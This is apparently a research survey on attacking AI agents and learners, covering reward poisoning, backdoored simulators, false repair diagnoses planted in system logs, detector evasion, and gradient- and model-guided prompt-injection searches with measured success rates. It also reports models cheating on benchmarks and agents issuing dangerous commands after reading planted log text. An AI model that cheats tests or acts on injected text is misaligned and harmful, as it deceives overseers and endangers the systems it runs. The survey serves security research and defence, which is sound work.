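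The margin covers what the attacker doesn't know about the values. Suppose a learner chooses between two routes worth 10 and 6 points, and an attacker wants it to take the second. An attacker who knows both values can subtract slightly more than 4 points from the first route's value. One who knows only that the difference is between 2 and 6 has to subtract slightly more than 6 to be sure the learner takes the second.

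The result shows that an attacker with enough access and feedback does not need prior knowledge. Rakhsha and colleagues give the example of a seller who posts fake reviews to mislead a shop's ranking system, but such a seller could not see and overwrite every reward. The proof also requires learners that reliably find good policies and an environment where every policy has some chance of reaching every state. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) examines when poisoning is possible in one mathematically simpler class of environments.

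*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who publishes a simulator, the software that stands in for the physical world while a robot learns. The attacker doesn't see or alter the rewards, which the victim calculates separately, and doesn't know what task the victim will train for. The simulator receives the robot's actions and returns the next state, occasionally adding a trigger, such as a visual pattern. If the robot responds with the action the attacker wants, the simulation continues as though the trigger had never appeared. Otherwise, the simulator replaces the robot's actions with random ones for several steps.

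Random actions usually earn poor rewards, so the robot learns to perform the attacker's action whenever it sees the trigger. The attacker needs to know only that acting at random is never the best policy for the task, which is true of nearly any task worth training a robot to do. Rathbun and colleagues demonstrated the attack on a real wheeled robot, leaving its rewards accurate but altering the simulated world that produced them. The robot normally avoided another vehicle at a crossing but accelerated into it when the trigger appeared.

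### False shortcuts for agents in use

Adversarial reward-hacking needs no access to training. Pasquini and colleagues introduced it in an attack on agents that diagnose and repair faults in computer systems. They first tried ordinary injections, which told the agent to ignore its instructions and do something else, but these had a success rate of "almost zero", Pasquini told CyberWire. They then planted a false diagnosis with an easy repair, such as replacing a program with an older version that has a security hole.

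Pasquini explains the name by comparison with the vacuum cleaner. Ordinary reward hacking results from a badly defined reward or environment, whereas here an adversary deliberately creates the easy solution. In his account, the agent accepts that solution to finish its task without the hard work of reading all the system's records.

The attack is a form of deception. An agent that installs the older program has acted on a false statement, as a human engineer might after reading a forged report. It has not repaired the fault, and it need not have satisfied any measure of success. The shortcuts in Thaman's tests, by contrast, worked. The identifiers that o3 copied were correct, and the scorer accepted them. This difference is the better objection to calling the attack reward hacking. A weaker objection is that nobody changes a reward and an agent in use may not receive one. That would also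 rule out much of what researchers already call reward hacking, since Thaman's models were not learning during the tests and their instructions did not mention a score.

The name is better understood as a hypothesis that the deception works because training has given agents a preference for easy solutions. Some indirect evidence supports this. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained mainly by reinforcement learning, cheated in 13.9% of Thaman's runs, compared with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which shares its architecture and initial training. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which planted shortcuts in text-based games, found more hacking as the games got harder, and Thaman also found more on harder tasks. If the same preference explains Pasquini's results, models that cheat more on benchmarks should also accept false repairs more often, especially for difficult faults, a pattern that gullibility alone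 would not produce.

The attack fits the definition of indirect prompt injection, and Pasquini calls it a tailored form of it. Unlike the injections that failed, it leaves the agent's task in place. It doesn't have to make the agent abandon what the user asked for, because it only gives the agent wrong information about how to do it, and an agent that repairs faults has to act on some of what it reads. However, the attacker needs to know more about the task, including at least what kind of problem the agent is trying to solve. A command to send money somewhere is the same whatever the agent is working on, but a false repair for a web server is useless against an agent that sorts invoices. For a fault-repairing agent, the kind of problem is clear from the purpose of the product.

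## An attack on IT-operations agents without prior knowledge

A large website may run on dozens of small programs that call one another. When one breaks, engineers have to find the fault quickly, because the company may lose money every minute the site is down. They look for it in the telemetry, the records a computer system keeps about itself. Telemetry includes logs, which describe single events such as a failed login, metrics, which are measurements over time such as memory use, and traces, which follow one visitor's request from program to program. Monitoring software stores these records and raises an alert when, for example, too many requests fail within a minute.

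Some companies now give part of this work to AI agents, a practice called AIOps (AI for IT operations). After an alert, the agent searches the telemetry, runs commands to inspect the system, and proposes a diagnosis and a repair. An engineer may then decide whether to make the repair, or an agent may make it without review. Pasquini told CyberWire that these agents have administrator-level privileges, which let them install software and change the network's routing.

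Telemetry comes from a company's own machines, but it can be untrustworthy because some of the text in it comes from strangers. For example, when a visitor asks for a page that doesn't exist, the web server usually logs the requested address. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore describes telemetry as "an observation channel that an adversary can write to".

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, used this channel to attack the agents that read it. They published the study at the 2026 USENIX Security conference, where the summary describes an attack that works "without any prior knowledge of the target system". In 180 trials, agents proposed the attacker's harmful repair 90% of the time.

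### What the attacker does not know

The attacker in the study is an outsider with the same access to a website as any visitor. They do not know which language model the agent uses, how the company has configured it, which parts of a visitor's request end up in the telemetry, or whether a person approves repairs. They cannot read or edit the telemetry, and they never see the agent's report. Earlier researchers who manipulated automated defence systems through telemetry assumed a much stronger attacker who had already broken into part of the network.

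The attack still works only if the company uses an agent of this kind, the website has a public interface, and at least one telemetry record includes something a visitor sent. Pasquini and colleagues expect almost any company with such an agent to meet the last condition.

### From a failed request to a harmful repair

The attacker first uses a program called AIOpsDoom to record the requests that a browser sends while someone uses the website, which produces a list of pages and forms that accept input. The attacker also runs a port scan, a routine check of which services a machine offers to the network. The scan often reveals the software and version behind each service.

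Next, the attacker needs a false diagnosis. Pasquini and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write such diagnoses from the scan results, the alert the attacker expected to cause, and the repair the attacker wanted. Each diagnosis gives a plausible cause for the alert and a repair that would fix such a fault. In one example, the supposed cause was that the web server did not support the current version of an encryption standard, and the repair was to install a replacement from a source the attacker controlled.

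The attacker gets this text into the telemetry by sending requests that are likely to fail. Well-run applications record errors in detail so that engineers can trace them, and the details often include what the visitor typed. The attacker doesn't know which inputs the application records, so AIOpsDoom tries nearly every one that a visitor can change. Older attacks on logs often broke the format of an entry to forge or hide events. This attack leaves the format intact, so software that only enforces the format does not stop it.

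The agent then has to start an investigation. If alerts trigger investigations, the attacker's burst of failed requests may be enough to raise an alert. If user reports trigger them, the attacker may be able to file a report. If the agent runs on a schedule, it will eventually read the planted text without further action by the attacker.

In a worked example, an agent using GPT-4o investigated a high number of errors on a social network. It listed the available metrics, read three of them, and fetched the web server's logs at its fifth step. One log entry recorded a failed attempt to follow a nonexistent user, with a diagnosis and a repair in place of the username. The agent also looked at the traces, then submitted the diagnosis and repair as its own conclusions.

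It also added the exact version number of the installed web server, which was not in the planted text. Pasquini and colleagues worry that such additions make a false diagnosis more convincing to a human reviewer, because they draw on details that are not public. But the version number may not have been secret, since the false diagnoses that GPT-4.1 wrote for the same application in another of their tests also included it.

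In a real attack, the company would then make the repair and the attacker would exploit the resulting weakness. The experiments stopped earlier, and a trial counted as a success once the agent submitted a repair that matched the attacker's.

### Results of the 180 trials

Pasquini and colleagues used three applications from AIOpsLab, a Microsoft benchmark for IT-operations agents: a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking site. They tested two agent designs. ReAct alternates between reasoning and acting, and Flash adds supervision of the workflow and a way to learn from past failures. Each design ran on GPT-4o and on GPT-4.1. The attacker wanted the agent to make one of three repairs: add an untrusted source of software, replace a program with a version that has known security flaws, or weaken a security setting. The team ran each of the 36 combinations five times on freshly installed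 machines. An alert went off when more than 100 requests failed within 60 seconds.

The team used OpenAI's o4-mini to judge whether the agent's repair matched the attacker's. They checked 20 of its verdicts by hand and found no mistakes, though a sample that small could easily miss an error rate of several percent.

The extended version of the paper gives the result for every combination. Added up by application and model, the attack succeeded this often:

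| Application | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social network | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 97% |
| Online shop | 28 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 92% |
| Hotel booking | 28 of 30 | 21 of 30 | 82% |
| All three | 96% | 84% | 90% |

The agent's design made little difference. The attack succeeded 91% of the time against ReAct and 89% against Flash. Replacing a program with an earlier, flawed version worked 93% of the time, and the other two repairs worked 88% of the time each. Pasquini and colleagues suggest that the first repair worked best because engineers often go back to an earlier version in real incidents.

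The online shop produces a lot of telemetry that visitors cannot influence, so the agent could easily miss the planted text. In four of the five failures there, the text never reached the agent. At the hotel site, visitors could influence only the traces, which recorded only the address of each request. Web addresses cannot contain spaces or some punctuation marks, so software replaces these with codes, which made the false diagnosis hard to read. Pasquini and colleagues give this as the reason for the hotel's lower rate.

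In the table, garbled text seems to have protected the hotel site only when the agent ran on GPT-4.1. With GPT-4o, the attack worked as often on the hotel as on the shop, and 9 of the 11 failed attacks on the hotel were against GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 also searched for longer on the hotel site, averaging 16 to 29 steps depending on the agent and the repair, compared with 11 to 13 for GPT-4o. Even so, GPT-4.1 proposed the attacker's repair in 21 of 30 trials.

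The published counts of hotel failures differ slightly. A success rate of 82% in 60 trials means 11 failures, which matches the extended version's list of results, but a chart in the conference version breaks down 13 hotel failures by cause. The chart's percentages (23.1, 30.8 and 46.2) correspond to 3, 4 and 6 failures out of 13, so the 13 is not just a misprint in the label. The chart may come from a slightly different set of runs. If 13 were correct, the hotel rate would be 78% and the overall rate 89%, which wouldn't change any conclusion.

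GPT-4.1, the more capable model, was harder to fool, which is the reverse of the pattern in the 2024 AgentDojo tests. A weak model's lack of skill does not protect it here, because the attacker only wants it to propose a repair, which it would do anyway.

Two smaller tests varied how the investigation started, using Flash with GPT-4.1, the combination that had resisted attacks best. When failed logins raised the alert, all 10 attacks succeeded. When the agent ran on a schedule and had no alert to investigate, 11 of 15 succeeded. The paper's text and table name different repairs as the attacker's goal in the scheduled test. With an alert, attacks on the same combination had succeeded 13 times out of 15 for one of the two repairs and 12 out of 15 for the other, so the lack of an alert made little difference whichever repair was the goal.

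### Ten generic phrases

Pasquini and colleagues also tried ordinary injections. They collected ten common phrases from public sources, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions and requests to play a character without ethical limits, and added the harmful repair to each. They planted these texts in the same way as the false diagnoses and switched off GPT-4o's optional safety filters so that the phrases would reach the model. They targeted the social network with ReAct and GPT-4o, where the false diagnoses had succeeded in all 15 trials.

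None of the generic phrases worked. In 54% of the runs the agent recognised malicious traffic, in 43% it ignored the planted text, and in 4% it ran out of steps. Ten phrases tried three times each make 30 runs, but the exact percentages fit 28, and Pasquini and colleagues do not explain the difference. The applications had no real fault, so the agent was right when it blamed the errors on malicious traffic. The same model missed this cause every time the planted text gave another explanation.

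This is strong evidence that the wording matters, but weaker evidence that knowledge of the target does, because the false diagnoses differed from the generic phrases in several ways. They contained no command to abandon the task, they offered a cause as well as a repair, and they mentioned software that the target seemed to use. Measuring the gain from scanning would require comparing a false diagnosis that uses the scan with an equally well-written one that names no particular software.

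One of the false diagnoses suggests that this gain may be small. On the social network, the attacker told agents to "downgrade" the web server to version 1.25.3 of nginx, a widely used program. The installed server was OpenResty 1.15.8.1, which is built on nginx 1.15.8, so the change would have installed a newer version. The agents still proposed the attacker's repair in all 20 trials, although they could look up the installed version and at least one agent did so in other trials. An attacker may not need accurate facts about a system if the agent doesn't check them.

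### Three detectors

Some companies use a detector, a separate model that looks for injections in what an agent reads. Pasquini and colleagues tested Microsoft's PromptShields, Meta's Prompt-Guard 2 and DataSentinel, an academic detector built on a language model. Each detector checked every line of telemetry and every command result separately. PromptShields and Prompt-Guard 2 caught none of the false diagnoses, and DataSentinel caught 15%.

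None of the detectors raised a false alarm, but this means little for the two that caught nothing, because they raised no alarms at all. DataSentinel's 15% detection rate may be more useful than it looks. If it applies to single lines, and an agent reads ten planted lines, the chance of at least one alarm would be about 80%, assuming detections are independent across lines. That assumption is doubtful when the lines contain nearly the same text.

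Pasquini and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor results. One is that a false diagnosis contains no command to abandon the task, which is what detectors look for. The other is that developers train detectors mostly on ordinary prose, which looks very different from log entries. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026), a benchmark of harmful instructions planted in cloud logs, supports the second explanation. Microsoft's detector caught 1 of 32 planted instructions, Google's Model Armor caught none, and an open-source detector caught 1. All three caught the same instructions when Shah removed the surrounding log format. False diagnoses might still escape detection as plain prose, because they contain no command to abandon the task.

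### What "no prior knowledge" includes

The attack depends on many facts, but it does not require inside information about the target. The attacker knows some of these facts from the start, collects others during the attack, and proceeds without knowing the rest.

| Fact | How the attacker deals with it |
|---|---|
| The company uses a fault-repairing agent | Guesses |
| The agent looks for a cause and a repair | Knows what such products are for |
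| Applications log errors along with what the visitor sent | Knows common practice |
| The site's pages and forms, and its server software | Finds out by browsing and scanning |
| The fault the agent will investigate | Causes it |
| Which inputs reach the telemetry | Tries nearly all of them |
| The model, its configuration, and whether a person approves repairs | Does without |

The first three facts are prior knowledge, though not about this target. An attacker who had never heard of AIOps agents would have no reason to write a false diagnosis. But an attacker who wrongly guesses that the company has such an agent loses little, because the planted text just stays in a log where no software acts on it.

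The attacker learns facts about the site and its software during the attack, so this knowledge isn't prior knowledge. A company could hide some of these facts, for example by configuring its servers not to show their version, but it can't hide the pages and forms, because its customers need them.

The attacker in this study causes the incident that the agent will work on, then writes a diagnosis to match, unlike someone who plants an email without knowing what the user will request. Keeping the agent's task secret would therefore give little protection. In the notation (m, w, s, T, u, l, d), the attacker does not know the model, its weights, the system prompt, the tools or the defences, but has a rough idea of the task (û) and the logs (l̂).

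AIOpsDoom also contains knowledge its makers gained by experiment. It attaches a short label to each false diagnosis, such as one that presents the text as a solution or a hint from a human. Pasquini and colleagues chose the first labels by hand because they worked, then had a language model write variations. They report that labels help particularly against highly capable models such as GPT-4.1, one of the two models in the main trials. Someone who runs the finished program doesn't need to know which model a company uses, but its makers had already learned what works on a likely one. Both target models came from OpenAI, so the trials give only limited support to the claim that the attack works on any model.

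### Conditions that helped the attacker

The three applications had no real faults, so the only alternative to the false diagnosis was the true one, that somebody was sending bad requests. During a real failure, the telemetry would also contain evidence of the actual fault, which an agent might find more convincing. An attacker could still create a false incident when nothing else was wrong, as the researchers did.

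The agents were also poor at diagnosis. Pasquini and colleagues ran Flash with GPT-4.1 three times on each of 12 benchmark tasks, without any attack or defence. It succeeded in half of the 36 runs but failed all nine that asked for a diagnosis. An agent that rarely finds the cause of a fault has few alternatives to a ready-made answer in the logs. The attack's high success rates may therefore partly reflect poor diagnosis, as well as the preference for easy solutions that the name "adversarial reward-hacking" implies. The study did not test an agent that diagnosed faults well, which would help to separate the two explanations.

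The defender in the main trials did not know such an attack existed and had taken no precautions against it. Pasquini and colleagues justify this by noting that earlier work on these agents had not considered manipulated telemetry. When they later reran the attacks with their own defence, AIOpsShield, which replaces visitors' text in the telemetry with neutral labels, none succeeded.

No human reviewer took part in the study either. The attacker doesn't know whether a person approves repairs, and tries to make the harmful one look ordinary enough to pass. Pasquini still advised CyberWire's listeners to have a person confirm any high-stakes action. That is sensible advice, but the study didn't measure how often an engineer would notice that a proposed repair was harmful. For a company that requires approval, the 90% figure is how often the attack leads the agent to propose a harmful repair,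 and successful break-ins could be much less common.

### Newer models

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 date from 2024 and 2025, and nobody appears to have published a rerun of the attack on models from 2026. Some later work on planted logs also uses older models. For example, *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) tested whether text in a log could make an AI security analyst dismiss an attack as harmless, but only on GPT-4o-mini.

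The closest test on newer models is Shah's, from April 2026. Shah had eight models act as cloud debugging assistants that could investigate and fix problems, and gave them logs, error reports and similar records to work with. Thirty-two records contained a harmful instruction and 10 were harmless. Each model processed each record five times, and the test software intercepted commands before they could do damage. The table shows how often a model's first dangerous command exactly copied the planted one, how often the model issued any dangerous command, and how often it did so after reading a harmless record.

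| Model | Copied the planted command | Any dangerous command | Dangerous command after a harmless record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

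Newer models generally did better than GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never copied a planted command, but it issued dangerous commands of its own in 19.4% of the trials with planted instructions and in none of the trials with harmless records, so the planted text apparently influenced it in some other way. Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands about as often with harmless records as with planted ones, so its overall rate probably reflects a general tendency to make changes. Both models recognised most of the injections but sometimes issued a dangerous command even after recognising one.

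Shah's results agree with those of Pasquini and colleagues on how the wording of an instruction affects whether a model obeys it. In five trials of each, GPT-4o always resisted an instruction that openly claimed to override the system and always obeyed one that cited an invented company procedure. Devstral 2 copied a planted command, and its stated reason was that "the resolution is documented in the logs".

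The success rates from the two studies are not comparable, however, even for GPT-4o. Shah put the text into the logs himself, so the test leaves out the difficulty of getting it there. The planted instructions also did not match an alert that the attacker had caused, which probably made them less convincing. Most importantly, Shah counted the commands that a model tried to run, whereas Pasquini and colleagues counted the repairs that an agent proposed. When Shah told the models to report their findings without making repairs, the rate of copied commands fell to 30% for Llama and to below 2% for all the others. If a model passed the planted command on to an engineer as a recommendation, Shah would count the model as safe, but Pasquini and colleagues would count the attack as successful.

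There is some evidence that outsiders' text reaches agents through commercial monitoring products as well as benchmark applications. PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* (2026) summarises demonstrations from the DEF CON security conference in August 2026 involving records kept by Cloudflare, Datadog and Sentry. In the Cloudflare case, the security software correctly blocked the attacker's request and logged it, and an agent with extensive permissions later read the log. All the demonstrations were controlled laboratory tests.

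## Knowledge of the model and its weights

An attacker might know only the name of an agent's model, be able to send the model inputs and read its replies, or have a copy of its weights. The attacker in the IT-operations study needed none of this knowledge or access, although the makers of the attack program had already practised on a model the agent was likely to use.

An attacker who knows which model an agent runs on can often test attacks on that model. If the model is open, such as Llama or Qwen, the attacker can download its weights. If it is closed, such as GPT-5 or Claude, the attacker can open an account with the provider and practise on the same model for weeks without sending anything to the agent. These tests don't include the operator's system prompt, tools and filters, so a text that works in them may still fail on the agent.

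An attacker who doesn't know the model's name can try to work it out from the agent's answers, or can prepare the attack on a surrogate model. An attack prepared on a surrogate has to transfer, meaning that the same text must also work on the agent's model.

### Search guided by gradients

Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, is a common way to use a model's weights to write attack text. Researchers developed it in 2023 for jailbreaking and later adapted it to prompt injection. The attacker writes an instruction in plain words and leaves it fixed. GCG then searches for a short string of tokens to put beside it, so that the model becomes as likely as possible to give a chosen reply y. With x for the whole planted text and c for the rest of the agent's input, it tries to minimise

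loss(x) = −log P(y | c, x)

For the chosen reply, Hofer and colleagues used a sentence agreeing to carry out the instruction. They also tried the exact tool call, which is longer and easier to get wrong, and it worked less well.

Trying every string is impossible. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 25 positions to fill, there are 10¹²⁵ of them. GCG instead improves one string step by step:

1. Start with an arbitrary string, such as a row of exclamation marks.
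2. Compute the gradient of the loss. For every position in the string, this gives a rough estimate of how much each possible replacement token would lower the loss.
3. Make a few hundred copies of the string, each with one token changed to a promising replacement.
4. Run the model on every copy, measure the actual loss, keep the best copy, and repeat from the gradient calculation.

GCG needs the weights only to calculate the gradient. An attacker who can obtain the probability of a chosen reply in another way can do everything else without them. The gradient is also an unreliable guide, because it describes the effect of a tiny change, and replacing a token is a large one. The strings GCG finds usually look like noise to a human reader.

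### Search led by another language model

Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) needs only the target's responses. An attacker model writes injections, the target agent reads them, and a third model, the evaluator, scores what the agent does. Hofer and colleagues adapted TAP for agents. Their version starts from three texts. The attacker model writes three new versions of each, the agent runs on all of them, and the program keeps the eight with the highest scores. It repeats this for up to five rounds and stops early if a text scores high enough.

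The evaluator scores the agent's apparent willingness to follow the planted instruction from 1 to 10, which lets the search build on partial successes. The attacker model receives the score, the agent's full response and its tool calls, which is far more feedback than someone who plants an email would normally get.

Neither helper model was reliable. The evaluator recognised every successful attack, but only 52% of the attacks it judged successful on the small open model Qwen3-4B had succeeded, and only 29% on GPT-5. Attacker models sometimes refused to write injections, and a few wrote injections containing open warnings to the agent not to trust them. With GPT-5-mini as the attacker model, about 47% of searches ended in an empty text or a refusal, and changing the instructions and the scoring cut this to 23%.

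### Both methods against the same agents

Hofer and colleagues chose five user tasks and four attacker goals from each of AgentDojo's four simulations, which gave 80 pairs. They repeated each search four times and tried each resulting text six times. TAP used GPT-5 as its attacker model. They also ran "universal" versions of both methods, which search for reusable text to put around any goal. The universal searches used 18 pairs of tasks from three of the simulations and left out the travel agency, so that the resulting text could be tested on a simulation the searches had not used.

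| Method | Success on Qwen3-4B | Success on GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, one task | 23.0% | under 1% |
| GCG, universal | 24.1% | under 1% |
| TAP, one task | 44.6% | 4.5% |
| TAP, universal | 45.2% | 4.7% |

Nobody outside OpenAI has GPT-5's weights, so the GCG figures for GPT-5 come from texts prepared on open models. On Qwen3-4B, GCG used the model's weights but did about half as well as TAP. A search for one task took 1.5 hours on a high-end graphics processor with GCG, compared with 0.6 hours with TAP, and a universal search took about 22 hours with GCG, compared with 2.4 hours with TAP.

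Gradients contributed little to GCG's success. In the Slack and office simulations, Hofer and colleagues replaced the gradient's suggestions with random tokens and changed nothing else. The random version succeeded about 33% of the time, compared with about 25% for the normal version. *May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison on 50 examples without tools, with the same starting strings and number of candidates for both versions. The difference was close to zero when averaged over several runs. Most of the progress seems to come from testing hundreds of candidates at each step.

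The table doesn't show that weights are useless to an attacker, because TAP and GCG differ in much more than access to the weights. For a single task, TAP can rewrite the whole injection, whereas GCG has to keep a blunt instruction and can only add tokens around it. TAP also used GPT-5, a much more capable model than its target, to write its attacks. When Hofer and colleagues used GPT-5-mini instead, TAP's success on Qwen3-4B fell from 44.6% to 36.6% for single tasks, and from 45.2% to 10.7% for universal attacks. Universal GCG succeeded 24.1% of the time, so which method works better depends on how capable a model the attacker can use. An attacker with the weights can also run TAP, so having them can't leave the attacker worse off.

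GPT-5 was the most resistant target. Universal TAP succeeded in under 5% of attempts on it, but succeeded at least once for 30% of the task pairs. The single-task version had almost the same success rate per attempt, but succeeded on only about 14% of the pairs. The 30% matters more to an attacker who can send the same agent many emails. *Automated Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Agents* (Hofer, 2025), the master's thesis that preceded the study, reports a far higher corresponding figure for TAP on Qwen3-4B, up to 72.5%.

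The two targets were also vulnerable to different kinds of text. Crude claims of authority often worked on Qwen3-4B at the first attempt, and universal TAP did almost as well against it in the travel simulation as in the three simulations it had trained on. GPT-5 mostly ignored such claims. The texts that worked on it looked like part of the document the agent was supposed to read, or presented the harmful action as a step the user's task required, much like the false diagnoses in the IT-operations study. Universal TAP never succeeded against GPT-5 in the travel simulation. GPT-5 also tended to ask the user for clarification, which stops an attack that depends on the agent acting alone.

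### Stronger attacks with the same weights

The best evidence that knowing a model's weights helps attackers comes from attacks on models trained to resist injection. StruQ and SecAlign are defences that fine-tune (further train) a model to ignore instructions in the part of its input marked as data. StruQ trains the model on examples of the right behaviour, while SecAlign trains it to prefer responses that follow the user's instruction over those that follow the planted one. SecAlign resisted almost every GCG attack in its developers' tests.

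Pandya and colleagues attacked both defences through the model's attention. When a language model produces its next token, each of its attention heads divides a total weight of 1 among the earlier tokens, which determines how much each of them influences the result. If the planted instruction were the only text in the input, the model would follow it. Their method, ASTRA, therefore looks for tokens that draw attention towards that instruction and away from everything else. It minimises

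Σ wₕ · (1 − aₕ), summed over the attention heads h

where aₕ is the share of a head's attention that goes to the planted instruction, and wₕ measures how strongly a small change in that head's attention affects the probability of the desired reply. ASTRA ignores the three-quarters of heads with the least effect. After 350 steps of this search, it switches to ordinary GCG for the last 150.

The table shows the results against SecAlign on 40 examples, with 500 steps for both methods. "Tokens" is the number of tokens the attacker may add to the instruction.

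| Defended model | Tokens | GCG | ASTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 20 | 12.5% | 20% |
| Llama-3 8B | 25 | 32.5% | 57.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 20 | 32.5% | 75% |
| Mistral 7B | 25 | 57.5% | 77.5% |

The difference on Llama-3 with 20 tokens is only three examples, but the other differences are large. Five extra tokens more than doubled GCG's success on Llama-3. An attacker who plants an email can easily add five tokens, so the 20-token limit in the original tests made the defence look stronger than it was.

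In *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025) kept GCG's loss but changed where the search starts. Fine-tuning alters a model gradually, and a developer usually saves copies along the way. They attacked an early copy, which was still vulnerable, then used the resulting string to start the attack on a slightly later copy, and repeated this until they reached the finished model. This raised GCG's success rate against SecAlign from near zero to up to 96%.

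Outsiders don't have the saved copies, but they can make substitutes if both the original model and the defended one are public. Each substitute is a weighted average of the two sets of weights:

θ(α) = (1 − α) · θ(original) + α · θ(defended)

Yang and colleagues made 51 models in this way, from α = 0 to α = 1, and attacked them in order. They succeeded on 18 of 20 examples against Llama-3 with SecAlign. Ordinary GCG succeeded on 3 of 50 (6%), and giving GCG as many steps as the new method made little difference. With a sample of 20, the new method's true success rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 97%, but all of that range is far above 6%.

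AI agents have since improved gradient attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), agents such as Claude Opus 4.6 received the code of 33 published methods and repeatedly wrote, tested and revised new ones, mostly by recombining known ideas. They developed these methods on small models unrelated to the eventual target, using the artificial task of making a model output random tokens. The best new methods succeeded on all 50 test examples against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a larger model trained to resist injection, while the best earlier method reached 82% after careful tuning. The search algorithm carried over from the small models, but an attacker still needs the target's own weights to run it.

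All these attackers had the weights, but their success ranged from a few per cent to 100% depending on how they used them. The failure of one gradient method is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe against attackers who have its weights. A defence that resists ordinary GCG may still fail against an attack with a better objective or starting point.

However, these tests were easier than attacking an agent in one respect, because the attacker usually only had to make the model print a single chosen word, with no tools involved. Pandya and colleagues also assumed that the attacker knew the model's entire input. The targets were open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so the results don't show how much the weights of a leading closed model would help someone attack an agent built on it.

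### Attacks prepared on another model

Hofer and colleagues tested GCG strings prepared on Qwen3-4B, unchanged, on seven other models, using 20 task pairs. They included only strings that had worked at least once on Qwen3-4B, so their figures overstate how well an average string would transfer.

| Target | Single-task strings | Universal strings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
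| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% each | under 2% each |

Size alone can't explain the failures, because the strings still worked on a Qwen model with almost 60 times as many parameters as the source. Models in one family share much of their training, and probably some of the quirks that GCG exploits. Yang and colleagues also found that attacks transferred within a family. A string prepared on Llama-3 with SecAlign worked 63.9% of the time on Meta-SecAlign-8B, which is built on Llama-3.1 and has a newer version of the defence. Strings prepared on Mistral and Qwen never worked on that model.

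With the weights of Meta-SecAlign-8B, Yang and colleagues ran five more steps of GCG on the Llama-3 string, which raised its success rate by about 14 percentage points to 78.3%. Because the target and the starting string stayed the same, this comes close to measuring how much knowledge of the weights helps an attacker who already has a closely related surrogate. The gain would presumably have been much larger for an attacker who had only a Mistral or Qwen model to practise on.

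People who write their own attacks evidently don't need to know a model's name if they can test the attacks on it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on agents that used 13 models. An attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and, in most scenarios, also leave no sign of it in the agent's answer. The organisers hid the models' names, but entrants could see how each model responded. Entrants succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

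The organisers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that broke Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on each of the others. Attacks that broke Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5, although they succeeded 25–64% of the time on other vulnerable models. The organisers suggest that an attack that defeats strong safety training exploits a weakness many models share, while a weak model can be broken by simple tricks that stronger models have learned to ignore. If so, an attacker should choose a surrogate that is at least as hard to attack as the target.

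Entrants could reuse what worked on one model against another. Some of the attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5 may therefore have first been used on other models, which would exaggerate how well they transfer. Even so, some wording clearly works widely. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks, which told the agent that it was inside a simulation, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on 9 models.

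Automated attacks can also transfer between model families. In *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling* (2025), Li, Zhang and colleagues used a surrogate's weights without computing gradients for the attack text. They recorded the surrogate's internal activity while it processed 20,000 attacks, and trained a classifier to distinguish those that worked from those that failed. They then changed attacks one token at a time, favouring changes that the classifier rated as likely to work. The resulting attacks read like ordinary language and succeeded 49.6% of the time across five models, and were prepared without querying the victim models. However, two of the five had also served as surrogates, and the attacks were direct injections typed in by a user.

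Two papers from October 2026 report transfer to newer models. The attack in *SEAL* (2026) poisons the tools that an agent uses. One version of its trigger text, prepared on small open models, still worked on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5. Text prepared on Qwen worked better on Llama than text prepared on Llama did on Qwen. Llama was generally the easier target, which fits the idea that a resistant surrogate is more useful. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) found that text prepared on an agent running one model still worked when the victim used another, and that more capable victims were more susceptible.

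GCG strings may therefore have failed to transfer to GPT-5 more because of the method and the surrogate than because of any general barrier between models. Hofer and colleagues prepared their strings on a single small model, and they say that searching on several models at once might help. *Learning to Inject* (2026), which trained a model to write attack strings, found an odd recurring pattern of tokens that succeeded on up to 70 task pairs on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

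### Practice on the target

In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who can query a leading model but has no access to its weights or token probabilities. They used reinforcement learning to train a small attacker model, based on Qwen3-4B, to write injections. The attacker model received a reward of 1 when an injection worked and 0 when it failed.

This training compares several injections written for the same case, and learns nothing if all of them fail or all of them succeed. If each injection has a probability s of working, the chance that a group of K contains both a success and a failure is

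1 − (1 − s)ᴷ − sᴷ

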